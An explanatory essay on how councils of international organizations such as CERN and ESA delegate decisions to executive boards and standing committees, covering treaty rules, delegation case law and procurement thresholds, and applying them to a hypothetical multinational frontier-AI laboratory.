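# Executive boards and standing committees between member-state councils and management

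## Why councils need a body that acts between their sessions

An international organization is an institution that states set up by treaty to do a job together, such as running a laboratory, building satellites or exchanging police information. Most have a council and a management. Every member state sits on the council, which has the final say and is called an assembly, a conference or a board of governors in some organizations. The management, meaning a director-general or executive director and the staff, runs the organization from day to day throughout the year, but the council's delegates meet for a day or two and then go home. Many organizations have therefore set up standing bodies, such as finance committees, programme boards or elected executive boards, which are permanent bodies of member-state representatives that work between council and management.

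### Council and management at CERN

CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics near Geneva, has a simple form of this arrangement. Its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) provides for a Council and a Director-General with a staff. Each member state has one vote in the Council and sends up to two delegates. According to CERN's *Our Governance*, one represents the government's administration and the other the country's scientific interests. The Director-General is the chief executive and attends Council meetings without a vote.

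A reserved decision is one that the founding treaty or the council leaves to the member states rather than to management. CERN has many of these, and the Council's rules of procedure, which came into force in July 2023, set out the majority for each (CERN, 2023). Admitting a new member state requires unanimity. Approving a new programme of activities, appointing or dismissing the Director-General, and widening the Director-General's authority to act for the organization each require two-thirds of all member states. The budget requires two-thirds of the states present and voting. *Overview of the Governance Structure of CERN* (Favre, 2017), written from inside the laboratory's legal service, explains that the Director-General prepares proposals in every field, the Council decides on them, and the Director-General carries out the decisions.

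The treaty also forbids the Director-General and the staff to seek or receive instructions from any government. This protects them from pressure, but it also means that the Director-General's approval, however well informed, does not count as approval by the member states. Political approval must come from the governments' representatives, who at CERN sit in the Council unless the Council has arranged otherwise.

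### How long a council takes to act

The treaty requires CERN's Council to meet at least once a year, but it meets far more often. *UK Committee on CERN (UKCC)*, a page by the British research funding agency UKRI, lists four regular rounds, in March, June, September and December, and the Council holds other sessions as well. CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Twenty-Third Session of the Council* (2025) took place in late September 2025 and its *Two Hundred and Twenty-Eighth Session of the Council* (2026) in late June 2026, so the Council met five more times in nine months.

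ESA, the European Space Agency, has a similar council with similar rules. The two sets of deadlines compare as follows.

| | CERN Council | ESA Council |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meetings | at least one a year | at least two a year |
| Agenda for an ordinary meeting | 21 days ahead, as for the notice | 14 days ahead |
| Documents for an ordinary meeting | 14 days ahead | 14 days ahead |
| Who can call an extraordinary meeting | the President or five member states | the Chairman or three member states |
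| Lead time for an extraordinary meeting | 10 days' notice, which the President may waive in extreme urgency | documents 10 days ahead |
| Documents for a decision that cannot wait | 7 days ahead, or less if no member state objects | no special rule |

At CERN, the President alone can waive the ten days' notice, but the seven days for documents can be waived only if no member state objects, so any delegation can insist on a week with the text. The Council also decides matters of substance on written proposals, and any member state can block an exception to that rule. ESA's rules contain no such waiver. They let the council add an item to the agenda after the meeting has opened, but it can decide on that item only if all delegations agree.

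Ministers are harder to assemble than delegates. ESA's council also meets at ministerial level every two to three years, and ESA reserves decisions on its main orientations, its level of resources and the start of new programmes for those meetings. According to ESA's *Media invitation* (2025), the last full ministerial council was held in Bremen on 26 and 27 November 2025. An intermediate meeting will follow in Rome on 15 December 2026, but ESA (2026) describes it as a step towards the programme and financial decisions of the next full council, CM28. Until CM28, early preparatory work has to fit within existing budgets.

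ESA's council now meets at delegate level far more often than its rules require. Its 337th meeting took place in October 2025 and its 350th in October 2026, so by the agency's own numbering it held thirteen further meetings in twelve months. The wait between meetings is now typically a matter of weeks, so the legal minimum is a poor guide to how long the states go without meeting.

Meeting more often does not shorten the preparation each meeting requires. Before every round of meetings at CERN, the UK's committee brings together the science ministry, the particle physics funding body and physicists to direct the British delegates and, where possible, agree a national position. Other member states have to reach a position too, though their methods may differ. CERN's Council also tries to get as close to unanimity as possible even where a simple majority would do, and an undecided state can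 delay consensus just as an opposed one can.

Some decisions, such as whether to approve an accelerator, can wait months for a council session without harm. The update of the European strategy for particle physics began in March 2024. The CERN Council received the recommendations in December 2025 and planned to decide at a dedicated session in May 2026, according to the European Physical Society's *The European Strategy for Particle Physics reaches an important milestone* (2025).

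The CERN Council's response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is better evidence on speed. Russia invaded on 24 February, and the Council condemned the invasion at an extraordinary session on 8 March, twelve days later (CERN Courier, *Council responds to Russia’s invasion of Ukraine*, 2022). Its resolution suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations with Russian institutions until further notice (CERN, *Two Hundred and Sixth Session of the Council*, 2022). The draft required the support of two-thirds of all member states (CERN, 2022). With 23 members, that meant 16 votes in favour, so a state's absence would have had the same effect as a vote against.

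After a meeting with member states on 28 February 2022, ESA (2022) said that ExoMars, its joint Mars mission with Russia, was very unlikely to launch that year. The Director General was to prepare a formal decision for the states. The council suspended the mission at its meeting of 16 and 17 March, three weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, and put on hold the missions that were to fly on Russian Soyuz rockets from the European spaceport. The specific proposals still had to wait for an extraordinary council in the following weeks, according to the Italian space agency's notice *The decision was reached by ESA during the Council meeting* (ASI, 2022).

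Twelve days is quick for 23 governments, but the conditions at CERN were close to ideal. All 23 had just voted the same way on the invasion at the United Nations General Assembly, so they already had their positions ready. The decision would also have lost little value if it had come a week later. On a technical question where governments start without a view, or with opposed views, they would probably need longer than twelve days.

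Even without emergencies, councils have a lot of business to get through. At its two-day session in June 2026, CERN's Council approved the draft budget for 2027, the scale of contributions and the next design phase of a proposed new collider. It also approved new rules on parental leave and a change in how the pension fund reduces the pensions of young surviving spouses. Most of the financial items came with a recommendation from the Finance Committee, where national officials had already reviewed them. Two days would hardly have been enough without that preparation.

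Not every council needs a body that can act in its place. CERN discontinued its Committee of Council in 2003, as a footnote in the CERN rules of procedure records, and the Council took over the committee's functions. A council of some two dozen states can meet more often instead. This is much less practical for an organization with close to two hundred members, and it does not help anyone who needs an answer before the documents are due.

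### Three questions that sort standing bodies

Names are of little help in telling standing bodies apart, since one organization's board does the work of another's committee. Three questions do better:

- Do all member states sit on the body, or only some?
- Does it prepare decisions for the council, or take them itself?
- Do its members act on instructions from their governments, or in a personal capacity?

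Subsidiary bodies under environmental treaties vary in the same way. They may have the full membership of the conference of the parties, a limited membership, or members who serve as individuals (Fitzmaurice, 2023, *Statute and Functions of the Conference of the Parties to a Treaty*).

Every member state can send delegates to ESA's Administrative and Finance Committee and its Industrial Policy Committee, but the two have different powers. The Administrative and Finance Committee makes recommendations on budgets, staff and legal matters for others to decide on. The Industrial Policy Committee approves procurement and contract proposals itself, so a company can receive a contract without the matter going to the council. CERN's Finance Committee both advises on financial matters and approves contracts.

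Only some member states sit on the Executive Committee of INTERPOL, the international police organization. According to INTERPOL's *Role of the Executive Committee*, the General Assembly elects its thirteen members, each from a different country. They prepare the Assembly's agenda, supervise how its decisions are carried out and oversee the work of the Secretary General. Other elected boards, including the International Monetary Fund's, go further and take final decisions for the whole membership. A small body is easier to convene than a large one, but it doesn't necessarily meet more often. INTERPOL's committee meets three times a year, less often than CERN's full Council.

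Some members act on government instructions, such as a British delegate to CERN who arrives with an agreed national line. Others are independent experts, such as the members of ESA's Oversight Committee, whom the council appoints to advise on the agency's internal controls. CERN's Audit Committee includes both, with at least one Council delegate and at least two external experts. An expert who sits in a personal capacity can decide during the meeting, but her vote commits no government. A delegate on instructions can speak for a government but may have to consult the ministry first. Any body meant to give political approval quickly has to account for that consultation, for example by having governments settle in advance how far their delegates may go.

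### Bureaus and scientific committees

A bureau, a group of officers who help the chair organize the council's meetings, also works between sessions and is easy to confuse with a standing body. CERN's version is the President's Group, which consists of the President, the two Vice-Presidents, the Director-General and the chairs of the Finance Committee and the Scientific Policy Committee. They discuss the agenda and help prepare and follow up each session, but the rules of procedure give them no power to decide anything on the Council's behalf.

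The distinction is less clear elsewhere. ESA's council has a Bureau on which every member state has a representative, so its composition resembles that of a full committee, but its only stated task is to assist the Chairman. Many environmental treaties have a conference of the parties as their supreme organ, which usually meets every one or two years. Fitzmaurice writes that the bureau such a conference elects helps run its sessions and may also act on its behalf between them. A bureau that uses this power acts as a standing body. A group qualifies if it can settle a matter of substance, or at least negotiate one among states before the council votes, but not if it only fixes dates and the order of business.

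The other kind is the scientific advisory committee. Under the *Scientific Policy Committee Revised Terms of Reference* (2008), CERN's committee meets at least five times a year, recommends research priorities and examines the laboratory's five-year plan. Its appointed members are scientists of the highest standing who act "ad personam and not as representatives of their countries", and some come from states that do not belong to CERN. When they endorse a project, the Council learns that it is good physics, but not whether any government is willing to pay for it or answer for it at home. ESA's Science Programme Committee has the same initials but is a standing body. Member states nominate its delegates, and it follows scientific projects from selection to execution.

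### Political approval within days

A laboratory that several states set up to build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) might face decisions that the states have reserved for themselves but that cannot wait for a council session. Suppose a model still in training turns out to be able to break into the control systems of power grids. The states may well have reserved the decisions on whether to continue training, who may use the model and whether to warn non-member governments. While the laboratory waits for an answer, either training continues and the danger may grow, or a very expensive computing centre stands idle. In both cases, a thief has more time to copy the model. The director could decide within hours but does not speak for the states. The full council does, but judging by CERN and ESA, it would need about one to three weeks. Could a small standing body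 give political approval in time, without handing the states' reserved decisions to staff?

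## What a council may delegate and what it must keep

A small board can speak for the member states only if they have given it the power to do so. *The Concept of International Delegation* (Bradley and Kelley, 2008) defines international delegation as two or more states empowering an international body to decide or act. States usually grant this power in the founding treaty. When a council passes part of its power to a board, lawyers call this further grant redelegation or sub-delegation.

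Bradley and Kelley count a council's grant of authority to its board as delegation, even though the board consists of governments that also sit on the council. They count it as delegation even for the states with a seat on the board, because a board that decides by majority can act over their objection. A G7 summit, where the leaders of seven large economies meet, involves at most a minimal delegation, because the leaders may reach agreements there but have not given the group any authority in advance.

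### Transfer, delegation, authorization and advice

The Oxford lawyer Dan Sarooshi complains that courts and scholars use words such as "transfer" and "delegation" almost interchangeably. In *Some Preliminary Remarks on the Conferral by States of Powers* (2003), he proposes to sort grants of power by how much the giver has given away. He asks whether the giver can revoke the grant, how far it controls the use of the power, and whether it may still use the power itself. He was writing about states and organizations, but the same tests work reasonably well for a council and its board.

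| | Can the council take the power back? | Can the council still decide the matter itself? | Who answers to the member states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | only through a change to the treaty | no | the board |
| Revocable delegation | yes | yes | the board for its decisions, the council for leaving the power there |
| Authorization of one act | yes, until someone has carried out the act | yes | the council for the decision, whoever acts for staying within it |
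| Advice | there is nothing to take back | yes, and nobody else can | the council |

A council can normally repeal its own resolutions, so a transfer of authority that it can't undo on its own usually comes from the treaty. Bradley and Kelley also treat advice as a kind of delegated authority, but it binds nobody, and the council remains responsible for any decision it bases on that advice.

Two United Nations operations of the 1990s show why it matters who grants a power. The Security Council set up a transitional administration in Eastern Slavonia, a region of Croatia, at the request of the parties to a local peace agreement, but it used its own powers under the UN Charter. When Croatia later wanted the administration to end at once, the Security Council extended it by six months. In Cambodia, the UN accepted powers that the country's rival factions had delegated to it in a peace settlement,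 and its administration had to follow any advice the factions agreed on, unless that advice conflicted with the settlement. A council that wants to be able to overrule its board should therefore delegate the power itself, or make sure the treaty lets it intervene.

Which organ made a decision may not matter to outsiders. In a 1962 advisory opinion, which Sarooshi quotes, the International Court of Justice said that if the wrong UN organ authorized spending, this would be irregular inside the organization, but the expense could still be the organization's. If a laboratory's board exceeded its powers by signing a contract, all the member states might have to help pay for it.

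### The non-delegation principle

A main organ of an international organization can generally delegate some of its powers even if the treaty does not mention delegation. The question is how far this goes. National legal systems have an old maxim that a delegate may not delegate further, and Sarooshi (2004), in *The Essentially Contested Nature of the Concept of Sovereignty*, argues that it applies to international organizations in a softened form. He derives three limits from it:

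- An organ must keep a power if the states gave it on condition that nobody else would use it. The treaty may state the condition, or it may be implied, for example where the states expected a particular organ to use the power under its own voting rules.
- An organ may pass on broad discretion only if it keeps enough control to change the resulting decisions at any time.
- Whatever limits the treaty places on a power also bind the body that receives it.

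States give a decision to a particular organ for a reason, such as who sits on it or how it votes, and they lose that benefit if another body decides instead. They also need to be able to hold someone to account. An organization answers to its members for how it uses its powers, but Sarooshi thinks that holding it to account often becomes harder in practice once it has delegated a power.

The limits are not equally secure. The rule that a delegated power remains subject to the treaty's limits is hard to dispute, since nobody can give away more power than they have. The rule against delegating broad discretion relies on national law, where it can be weak. The US Supreme Court struck down two delegations in 1935 because Congress had given too little guidance. In a 1996 judgment, which Sarooshi quotes, the Court noted that it had since upheld every delegation under similarly sweeping standards,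 including one to regulate broadcasting in the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". International organizations also often lack a court that could hear a challenge, so in many of them a dispute about delegation would probably end in an argument between governments' legal advisers.

### Meroni and the short-selling case

The best-known judgment on delegation arose from a dispute over scrap metal. In the 1950s the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Union, was short of scrap, and imports cost more than local supplies. Its executive, the High Authority, made all steel companies share the extra cost. Two Brussels agencies set up under private law ran the scheme and fixed each company's contribution. When Meroni, a pair of medium-sized Italian steel companies, did not pay, the High Authority ordered it to, and Meroni sued.

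The Community's court annulled the payment orders in 1958. The High Authority had to give reasons for its decisions, and the court could review them, but neither safeguard applied to the agencies. The agencies therefore had wider powers than the body that had appointed them. The court held more generally that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers, whose use a court can check against objective criteria. If it delegates wide discretion, the delegate's choices replace its own, and responsibility passes to the delegate. The High Authority had kept a right to refuse approval, but the court found this insufficient. Sarooshi infers that a right to change the agencies' decisions would have been enough.

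Patrin (2021), in *Meroni Behind the Scenes*, examined the court's files and found that the dispute was less technical than it looks. The companies complained that big Italian steel firms dominated the agencies, so competitors helped set how much they owed. She also shows that the court went beyond the parties' arguments when it asked whether such a delegation was possible at all.

EU legislators later created many agencies whose powers were hard to square with this judgment. It was tested after the financial crisis, when a 2012 regulation allowed the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to restrict short selling, in which investors sell shares they do not own, hoping to profit when the price falls. The United Kingdom asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the power, which it thought gave ESMA very wide political discretion. The Advocate General, who advises the court, thought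 the usefulness of agencies had to be balanced against the risk of "uncontrollable centres of arbitrary power", a phrase quoted in European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU* (2014).

The United Kingdom lost. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014), a press release on the ruling, lists the conditions that persuaded the judges:

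- There must be a threat to financial markets or to the stability of the financial system, with effects across borders.
- National authorities must have failed to act, or their measures must have proved inadequate.
- ESMA must consult the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches over the financial system as a whole, and notify the national authorities.
- ESMA must review each measure at least every three months, so a measure can only be temporary.

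The court concluded that these powers were precisely delineated and open to judicial review. In Patrin's view, the ruling confirmed Meroni without settling its scope. In practice, though, it looks like a relaxation of Meroni. Two competent regulators could disagree about whether a market panic threatens the stability of the financial system. The court accepted that much judgment because the conditions, the time limit and the possibility of review limited it.

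Neither ruling binds an organization outside the EU's legal order, such as CERN, ESA or a new AI laboratory. The facts differ too, since the Brussels agencies were private bodies and a standing committee consists of governments. On a committee of the whole, every state that could vote in the council can still vote, so Meroni has little relevance as long as the committee also keeps to the majority the treaty requires. An elected board is a harder case, because the complaint behind Meroni applies to it quite well. Much like the Italian steel companies, a state without a seat is bound by a decision that others took, and some of those others may be its rivals.

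### What treaties permit

Most of this uncertainty disappears if the treaty addresses delegation directly. Article V.12 of CERN's Convention requires the Council to set up a Scientific Policy Committee, a Finance Committee and whatever other subordinate bodies it needs. Two-thirds of all member states must approve the terms of reference. The article does not mention powers of decision, but it seems better to read it as allowing the Council to delegate them, at least for decisions that do not require a special majority under the treaty. It provides for bodies for the "execution and co-ordination" of programmes, and it is difficult to execute a programme without deciding anything. The argument against this reading is that Article VI expressly allows the Council to delegate authority to the Director-General, so the drafters could have expressly permitted delegation in Article V.12 too.

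ESA's founding treaty is clearer. Article XI.8 of the *Convention on the Establishment of a European Space Agency* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1981) lets two-thirds of all member states decide when a subordinate body may take decisions. It also requires the Council to let the Science Programme Committee take decisions on the mandatory scientific programme. The Council keeps control of the annual budget and the level of resources, which all member states must agree for five years at a time. The committee can therefore choose between missions but cannot commit governments to more money.

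Under the Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund, the Board of Governors, which is the fund's council, may delegate powers to the Executive Board, except those that the Articles give directly to the governors. No majority of governors can override this limit without amending the Articles. This protects states well, but it requires the drafters to foresee which decisions will become urgent.

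### A unanimity rule and a seven-state board

Suppose a treaty with twenty member states requires unanimity for some decision, so any one of them can block it. If the council lets a board of seven states take that decision by majority, four states can bind the other sixteen, thirteen of which have no vote.

This delegation is very probably invalid. The states accepted the power on the understanding that each would have a veto, and the council can't pass the power on without that limit. The wording of the treaty may also support this conclusion, since new members join CERN by "a unanimous decision of all the Member States", which seven states cannot make on their own. CERN's power to create committees doesn't help either. If it reached this far, two-thirds of the members could set up a committee and so remove everyone else's veto.

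Delegation is harder to object to when the vote for it is unanimous, because no state loses its veto against its will. But a state that agrees to a procedure has not agreed to each later decision, and its parliament may have approved the treaty because of the veto. States that want to give up the veto can amend the treaty. At CERN, every member must accept an amendment in writing, and the President must inform members of a proposed amendment at least three months before the Council discusses it.

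In 1955 the International Court of Justice found that the UN General Assembly could not adopt the unanimity rule of the old League of Nations Council without amending the UN Charter. Sarooshi objects that the court never explained why, and that states can also amend a treaty informally, by accepting a practice that departs from it. For instance, the Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the Security Council's permanent members for important decisions. The council nevertheless adopted such decisions when a permanent member abstained, and in 1971 the court upheld this practice because the UN's members had generally accepted it.

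By that route, a board could perhaps acquire a power that the treaty does not give it, but that power would be a fragile basis for urgent decisions. The international lawyer Michael Akehurst, whose approach Sarooshi finds useful, would require as much support for an informal amendment as for a formal one, so one objecting state could defeat the practice where the treaty requires unanimity for amendments. States must also know about a decision before their silence can count as consent, and they may not know what a board has decided unless the secretariat tells them.

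The unanimity requirements discussed so far come from the treaty itself. CERN's rules of procedure also allow the Council to demand consensus on decisions of major importance, to secure strong political support. The Council can presumably relax such a demand itself, since it comes from the Council's own rules and not from the Convention. Before creating a board, a council therefore needs to check whether each special majority comes from the treaty or from its own rules.

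### Conditions set in advance

A more promising way to combine a veto with speed is for the council to take the reserved decision itself, by the majority the treaty requires, and make it depend on conditions. The board would then only decide whether those conditions are met. Each state could use its veto when the council adopted the conditions, and the board would have a defined executive task of the kind that Meroni permits.

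ESA's treaty has a similar arrangement for sensitive technology. Two-thirds of all member states must approve the rules for transferring ESA's technology and products outside member states' territories, and individual transfers are then authorized under those rules.

Whether such a delegation is lawful depends mostly on how the council words the conditions. Suppose the AI laboratory's treaty requires unanimity before a non-member government gets access to a model. The council might unanimously grant access to one named government for the next three months on two conditions. An outside evaluator must report that the model failed in all twenty attempts to attack a simulated power grid, and inspectors must have approved the receiving site within the past six months. A board of seven can check these conditions by reading two reports. If the council had granted access "where the benefits outweigh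 the risks", the board would be making the choice that the treaty reserves for all twenty states.

Many useful conditions will fall between these two. The short-selling case suggests that a board may exercise some judgment if the council requires it to consult, give reasons and review the measure. But the EU has a court that can check whether ESMA kept to its limits. A laboratory without one would need a substitute, such as an independent reviewer or a right for any member state to bring the board's finding before the council. Later review is of little use if the decision was to hand over a copy of the model, because nobody can reliably take a copy back, so the states have to exercise their control over such decisions beforehand.

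The conditions must also fit the decision that the treaty describes. If the treaty requires all members to agree to a state's admission, they can probably approve a named candidate subject to conditions. A standing promise to admit any state that meets a list of criteria is more doubtful, since the members may have wanted a veto over each candidate.

An authorization should also have an expiry date. If repealing it also required unanimity, a state that changed its mind could not withdraw its consent if any other state wanted to keep the arrangement. With an expiry date, the authorization lapses unless every state agrees to renew it.

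Even well-drafted conditions only cover what the council foresaw. If the evaluator reported that the model had failed against the power grid but could shut down a water supply, both conditions would still be met, and the board would have no authority to refuse access. The council can guard against this by letting the board suspend an authorization and refer the matter back to the council. The states would keep the power to decide, but they would have to wait for the council again.

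## Committees on which every member state sits: finance committees and programme boards

A council avoids most of the trouble over lost vetoes by delegating to a committee of the whole, a standing body on which every member state has a seat. The benefit to the council is less obvious, though, because the same governments sit on both bodies. CERN and ESA both rely heavily on such committees, so their rules and records are useful evidence of what a council gains.

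### What CERN's Finance Committee recommends and what it decides

Under the terms of reference for CERN's Finance Committee (CERN, 2022), each member state must appoint one or two representatives and may send up to two advisers with them. The Council appoints the chair for a year at a time, and the chair may not represent a member state while in office. The committee meets at least once before every ordinary session of the Council. It can also meet in closed session, which the Director-General may attend only by invitation.

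On most matters the committee only advises. It makes recommendations to the Council on the annual budget, the medium-term plan (the laboratory's programme and spending for the coming years), the financial and procurement rules, long-term loans, the accounts and the staff rules. In this role it is a preparatory committee, working on proposals that the Council then adopts or rejects.

The committee decides few things itself. Under authority delegated by the Council, it approves the award of contracts and the sale of property worth more than CHF 750,000, or more than CHF 200,000 if there was no competitive tender. It can also ask the external auditors to examine a particular matter. The financial protocol to CERN's treaty separately lets it set the terms on which member states pay their contributions, after consulting the Director-General.

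The Council still decides on plans and rules itself but has delegated decisions on individual transactions. A contract normally uses money the states have already granted in the budget, so a bad award may waste money but does not commit any government to pay more.

### Counting states and counting money

The committee tries to reach consensus. If it has to vote, each member state has one vote. Most recommendations need a double majority, meaning that enough states must vote in favour and those states must together pay a large enough share of CERN's budget.

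| Item | Committee's role | States in favour | Contributions in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract awards | decides | simple majority of those voting | no requirement |
| Financial statements, pension fund rules | recommends | simple majority of those voting | 51% of all contributions |
| Staff rules, scale of contributions | recommends | two-thirds of all members | 51% of all contributions |
| Medium-term plan | recommends | simple majority of those voting | 70% of contributions present and 51% of all |
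| Annual budget | recommends | two-thirds of those voting | 70% of contributions present and 51% of all |
| Projects outside the medium-term plan | recommends | two-thirds of all members | 70% of contributions present and 51% of all |

For the 70 per cent test, an abstention counts as a vote against but an absence does not, so a large contributor that wants to block the budget has to attend. Suppose all members attend, and two large contributors that together pay 31 per cent of the budget abstain on next year's draft while everyone else supports it. The votes in favour represent 69 per cent of the contributions present, so the committee does not recommend the budget. If the two had been absent, the supporters would have held all the contributions present and 69 per cent of the total, and the recommendation would have passed.

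Contract awards, the committee's most important final decisions, have the least demanding voting rule. Members' financial contributions do not count, and neither do abstentions. A majority of the member states makes a quorum, so with 23 members, as CERN had in 2022, twelve could meet and seven of them could award a contract. That seems acceptable for a purchase within an agreed budget, but it would be a weak basis for a decision that CERN's treaty reserves for two-thirds of all members.

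### When the committee withholds its recommendation

Some proposals need a positive recommendation from the Finance Committee before the Council votes on them. Under Rule 11(c) of the Council's rules of procedure, if the committee does not give one, the Council discusses the proposal but does not vote on it straight away. It sends the proposal back with its comments, either to management for changes or to the committee for further consideration. If the committee withholds its recommendation a second time, the Council may vote anyway.

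The committee can therefore delay a proposal but cannot veto it. The second round should happen within a reasonable time, but the rule sets no specific deadline. Since CERN has four regular rounds of meetings a year, a budget that fails in June would probably come back in September, unless the Council, the chair or five member states call an extra committee meeting.

Governments may refuse in the committee what they accept in the Council. One reason is that a state may send different people to each, for example a budget official to the committee and a physicist to the Council. The committee's double majority is probably the more important reason. The voting majorities listed in the CERN Council's rules are based only on the number of states, so a large contributor has extra weight in the committee and none in the Council. States that pay more than 30 per cent of the contributions can hold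 up a budget twice in committee, but two-thirds of the states voting in the Council can then adopt it over their objection. The other members would still have good reason to keep negotiating, because they would be asking the objectors to pay for almost a third of a budget they had opposed.

A three-month delay is tolerable for a budget that management submits well before the year begins, but the power to delay amounts to a veto when a decision loses its value within a week. A laboratory that copied Rule 11(c) would have to exempt urgent decisions or limit the committee's second round to a few days.

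### Value thresholds

CERN placed 29,300 orders and signed 340 contracts in 2025, according to its *Annual Procurement Report 2025*. No committee of governments could review all of them, so organizations usually set a value threshold. Management places contracts below it on its own, and the states approve those above it.

The thresholds vary widely. In *Discussion of proposed revisions of the Procurement Rules*, Lara (2023) presented a comparison of ten organizations to the officials who help their countries' firms win CERN contracts. The amounts below are in millions of Swiss francs, with one euro counted as one franc. The last column shows the threshold for competitive tenders divided by annual spending.

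| Organization | Approval needed from | Approval needed without competition | Annual spending | Threshold as share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | 0.75 | 0.2 | 500 | 0.15% |
| European Molecular Biology Laboratory | 1 | 1 | 78 | 1.3% |
| ESA | 2 (varies by type of contract) | 2 (varies by type of contract) | 2,500 | 0.08% |
| European Southern Observatory (ESO) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 120 | 0.4% |
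| European Synchrotron Radiation Facility | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 1% |
| European Spallation Source | not applicable | not applicable | 130 | – |
| Fusion for Energy | 20 | 20 | 200 | 10% |
| Institut Laue-Langevin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 1% |
| ITER | 2.5 (5 for construction) | 1 | 350 | 0.7% |
| Square Kilometre Array Observatory | 0.5 | 0.25 | 115 | 0.4% |

ESO, which runs telescopes in Chile, needs approval for purchases of CHF 500,000 or more, as do three other organizations. Fusion for Energy, the EU body that supplies Europe's share of the ITER fusion reactor, needs it only for purchases of 20 million or more. CERN and ESA had the lowest thresholds relative to what they spend. The figures show little agreement on how large a purchase management should be free to make without approval, but they are not evidence that one organization buys better than another.

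CERN's threshold was low mainly because it had stayed at CHF 750,000 since 1965, when that sum equalled 0.6 per cent of the member states' contributions. By 2023 the same percentage came to CHF 7.2 million. Inflation and a growing budget had brought more and more routine purchases before the committee, although no government had asked for this.

According to Lara's figures, the committee received 228 contract papers over five years, or about 46 a year, and only 14 a year concerned contracts above CHF 5 million. If the threshold had kept pace with the budget, more than two-thirds of the papers would not have gone to the committee.

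CERN's procurement service proposed a much smaller increase, to CHF 1.5 million. It expected this to remove about nine papers a year, or 19 per cent, and to shorten each of the tenders concerned by about three months. Governments would no longer vote on these contracts, but their national liaison officers would keep receiving the same information. Before CERN placed a contract, the officers would see which firms it had invited and what prices those firms had offered, and they would have two weeks to ask questions.

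The Council approved the change unanimously in June 2024, and the 2025 report gives CHF 1.5 million as the new threshold for the committee's approval. The report describes efficiency gains, but its main example has little to do with the committee. CERN had also doubled the value at which it must carry out a full market survey and tender, and as a result 65 purchases took about three months instead of nine. If the committee's workload has fallen as Lara predicted, it now sees about 37 contract papers a year, for roughly one in nine of the contracts CERN signs.

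### How long approval takes, and why governments want it

Bellini-Devictor's *Supplies >200kCHF*, a training course for CERN staff who buy equipment, warns that the Finance Committee's approval may add up to 12 weeks to a purchase. CERN's regular rounds of meetings are about 12 weeks apart, so a contract that just misses one meeting waits for the next. Most of the delay is therefore probably waiting time, which the committee could cut by meeting more often. CERN also has an accelerated written procedure for exceptional cases.

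Governments accept the delay partly because contracts return money to their countries. ESA measures this with a return coefficient, which its treaty defines as a country's share of the contracts by value divided by its share of the contributions. The ideal value is 1. The council sets a lower limit of at least 0.8, and if a country seems likely to fall below that limit, the Director General must propose a remedy. CERN can reserve some tenders for firms from countries with especially poor returns. In 2025, only two member states had averaged below CERN's benchmark of 0.4 over the previous four years.

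The rules also protect individual firms. ESA needs the agreement of a company's home state to exclude that company from competing in a field on grounds of industrial policy. This gives one government a veto in an organization that usually decides such things by majority. National officials guard contracts closely because they can easily see who gains and who loses from them, and this may explain the low thresholds at CERN and ESA better than any mistrust of management's technical judgement.

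A value threshold works well for contracts because everyone can see the price, and it is a reasonable guide to how much the states care. Price would be a worse guide for AI models, because a cheap model can be dangerous and, if training costs fall, a fixed spending threshold lets ever more capable models through without a vote. CERN's threshold drifted the other way for sixty years before anyone corrected it.

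### The committee that CERN no longer needs

For decades CERN also had a general-purpose committee of all member states, the Committee of Council. The Council held ordinary sessions only in June and December, and the same delegates met less formally as the Committee between sessions. According to CERN's *Archives of Council and Committee of Council*, they monitored progress and discussed with the Director-General the proposals he planned to submit to the Council.

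For the yearly salary adjustment, for example, the committee considered the proposal in the autumn and the Council decided in December. Since CERN discontinued the committee in 2003, the Council itself has considered the proposal in September and decided in December. The preparatory step remained, but it did not need a separate body, because the committee had the same delegates as the Council and no field of its own. CERN kept the Finance Committee, whose members deal with budgets and tenders that the Council would otherwise have to handle itself.

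### ESA's Science Programme Committee

ESA lets its Science Programme Committee choose the missions in its scientific programme, which is a much bigger decision than awarding contracts. Every member state must pay into the programme, and the council sets the programme's budget.

In the latest round of decisions, ministers gave the programme €3,787 million for five years in November 2025, according to ESA's *Funding boost unlocks future space science programme* (2025). That included a rise of 3.5 per cent a year above inflation until 2028. The following June the committee decided how to spend some of the money. It extended 13 missions, among them the Hubble and Webb space telescopes, as reported in Agence Europe's *ESA extends 13 scientific missions* (2026). It also adopted Arrakihs, a small mission to study very faint structures in the universe, which ESA plans to launch in 2030. The vote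 was unanimous among the 23 member states, according to the ARRAKIHS project's website.

Scientists elsewhere in Europe had lost the competition for that launch, and their governments still had to help pay for the winner. This arrangement works because the ministers fix the total first, so the committee can argue about which mission offers the best science without reopening how much each country pays.

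The committee does not decide particularly fast. At the same June meeting, ESA recommended Plasma Observatory, a group of seven satellites to study the Earth's magnetic surroundings, as its next medium-sized mission. The committee noted the recommendation and left the formal decision to its November meeting, according to Plasma Observatory's *ESA science missions get green light for new discoveries* (2026). The five-month wait is short compared with the life of a space mission, and governments can use it to consult their own scientists.

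### Industrial policy and technology transfer

ESA's Industrial Policy Committee has roughly the same role in contracts as CERN's Finance Committee, but the states become involved earlier. An annex to the treaty requires the Director General to submit a procurement plan before inviting bids for any contract above a certain value. Once the states have approved the plan, the Director General awards the contract without consulting them again, unless the preferred bid would contradict what they approved or they have asked for a review in advance.

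Approval at this stage helps when time matters, because governments settle the terms before a finished deal is waiting for a signature. They sometimes still have to review the matter again later. After ESA had chosen two small Earth observation missions, HiBiDiS and SOVA-S, the committee still had to give its approval at its next meeting before ESA could sign the contracts, according to European Spaceflight's *ESA Greenlights Two Budget-Friendly Earth Observation Missions*.

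Value thresholds alone would miss small contracts that raise problems, so the annex also requires the Director General to submit any contract, however small, that the rules do not adequately cover or that might conflict with them. The Director General judges which contracts qualify, however, so the states depend on management to notice a problem and admit it.

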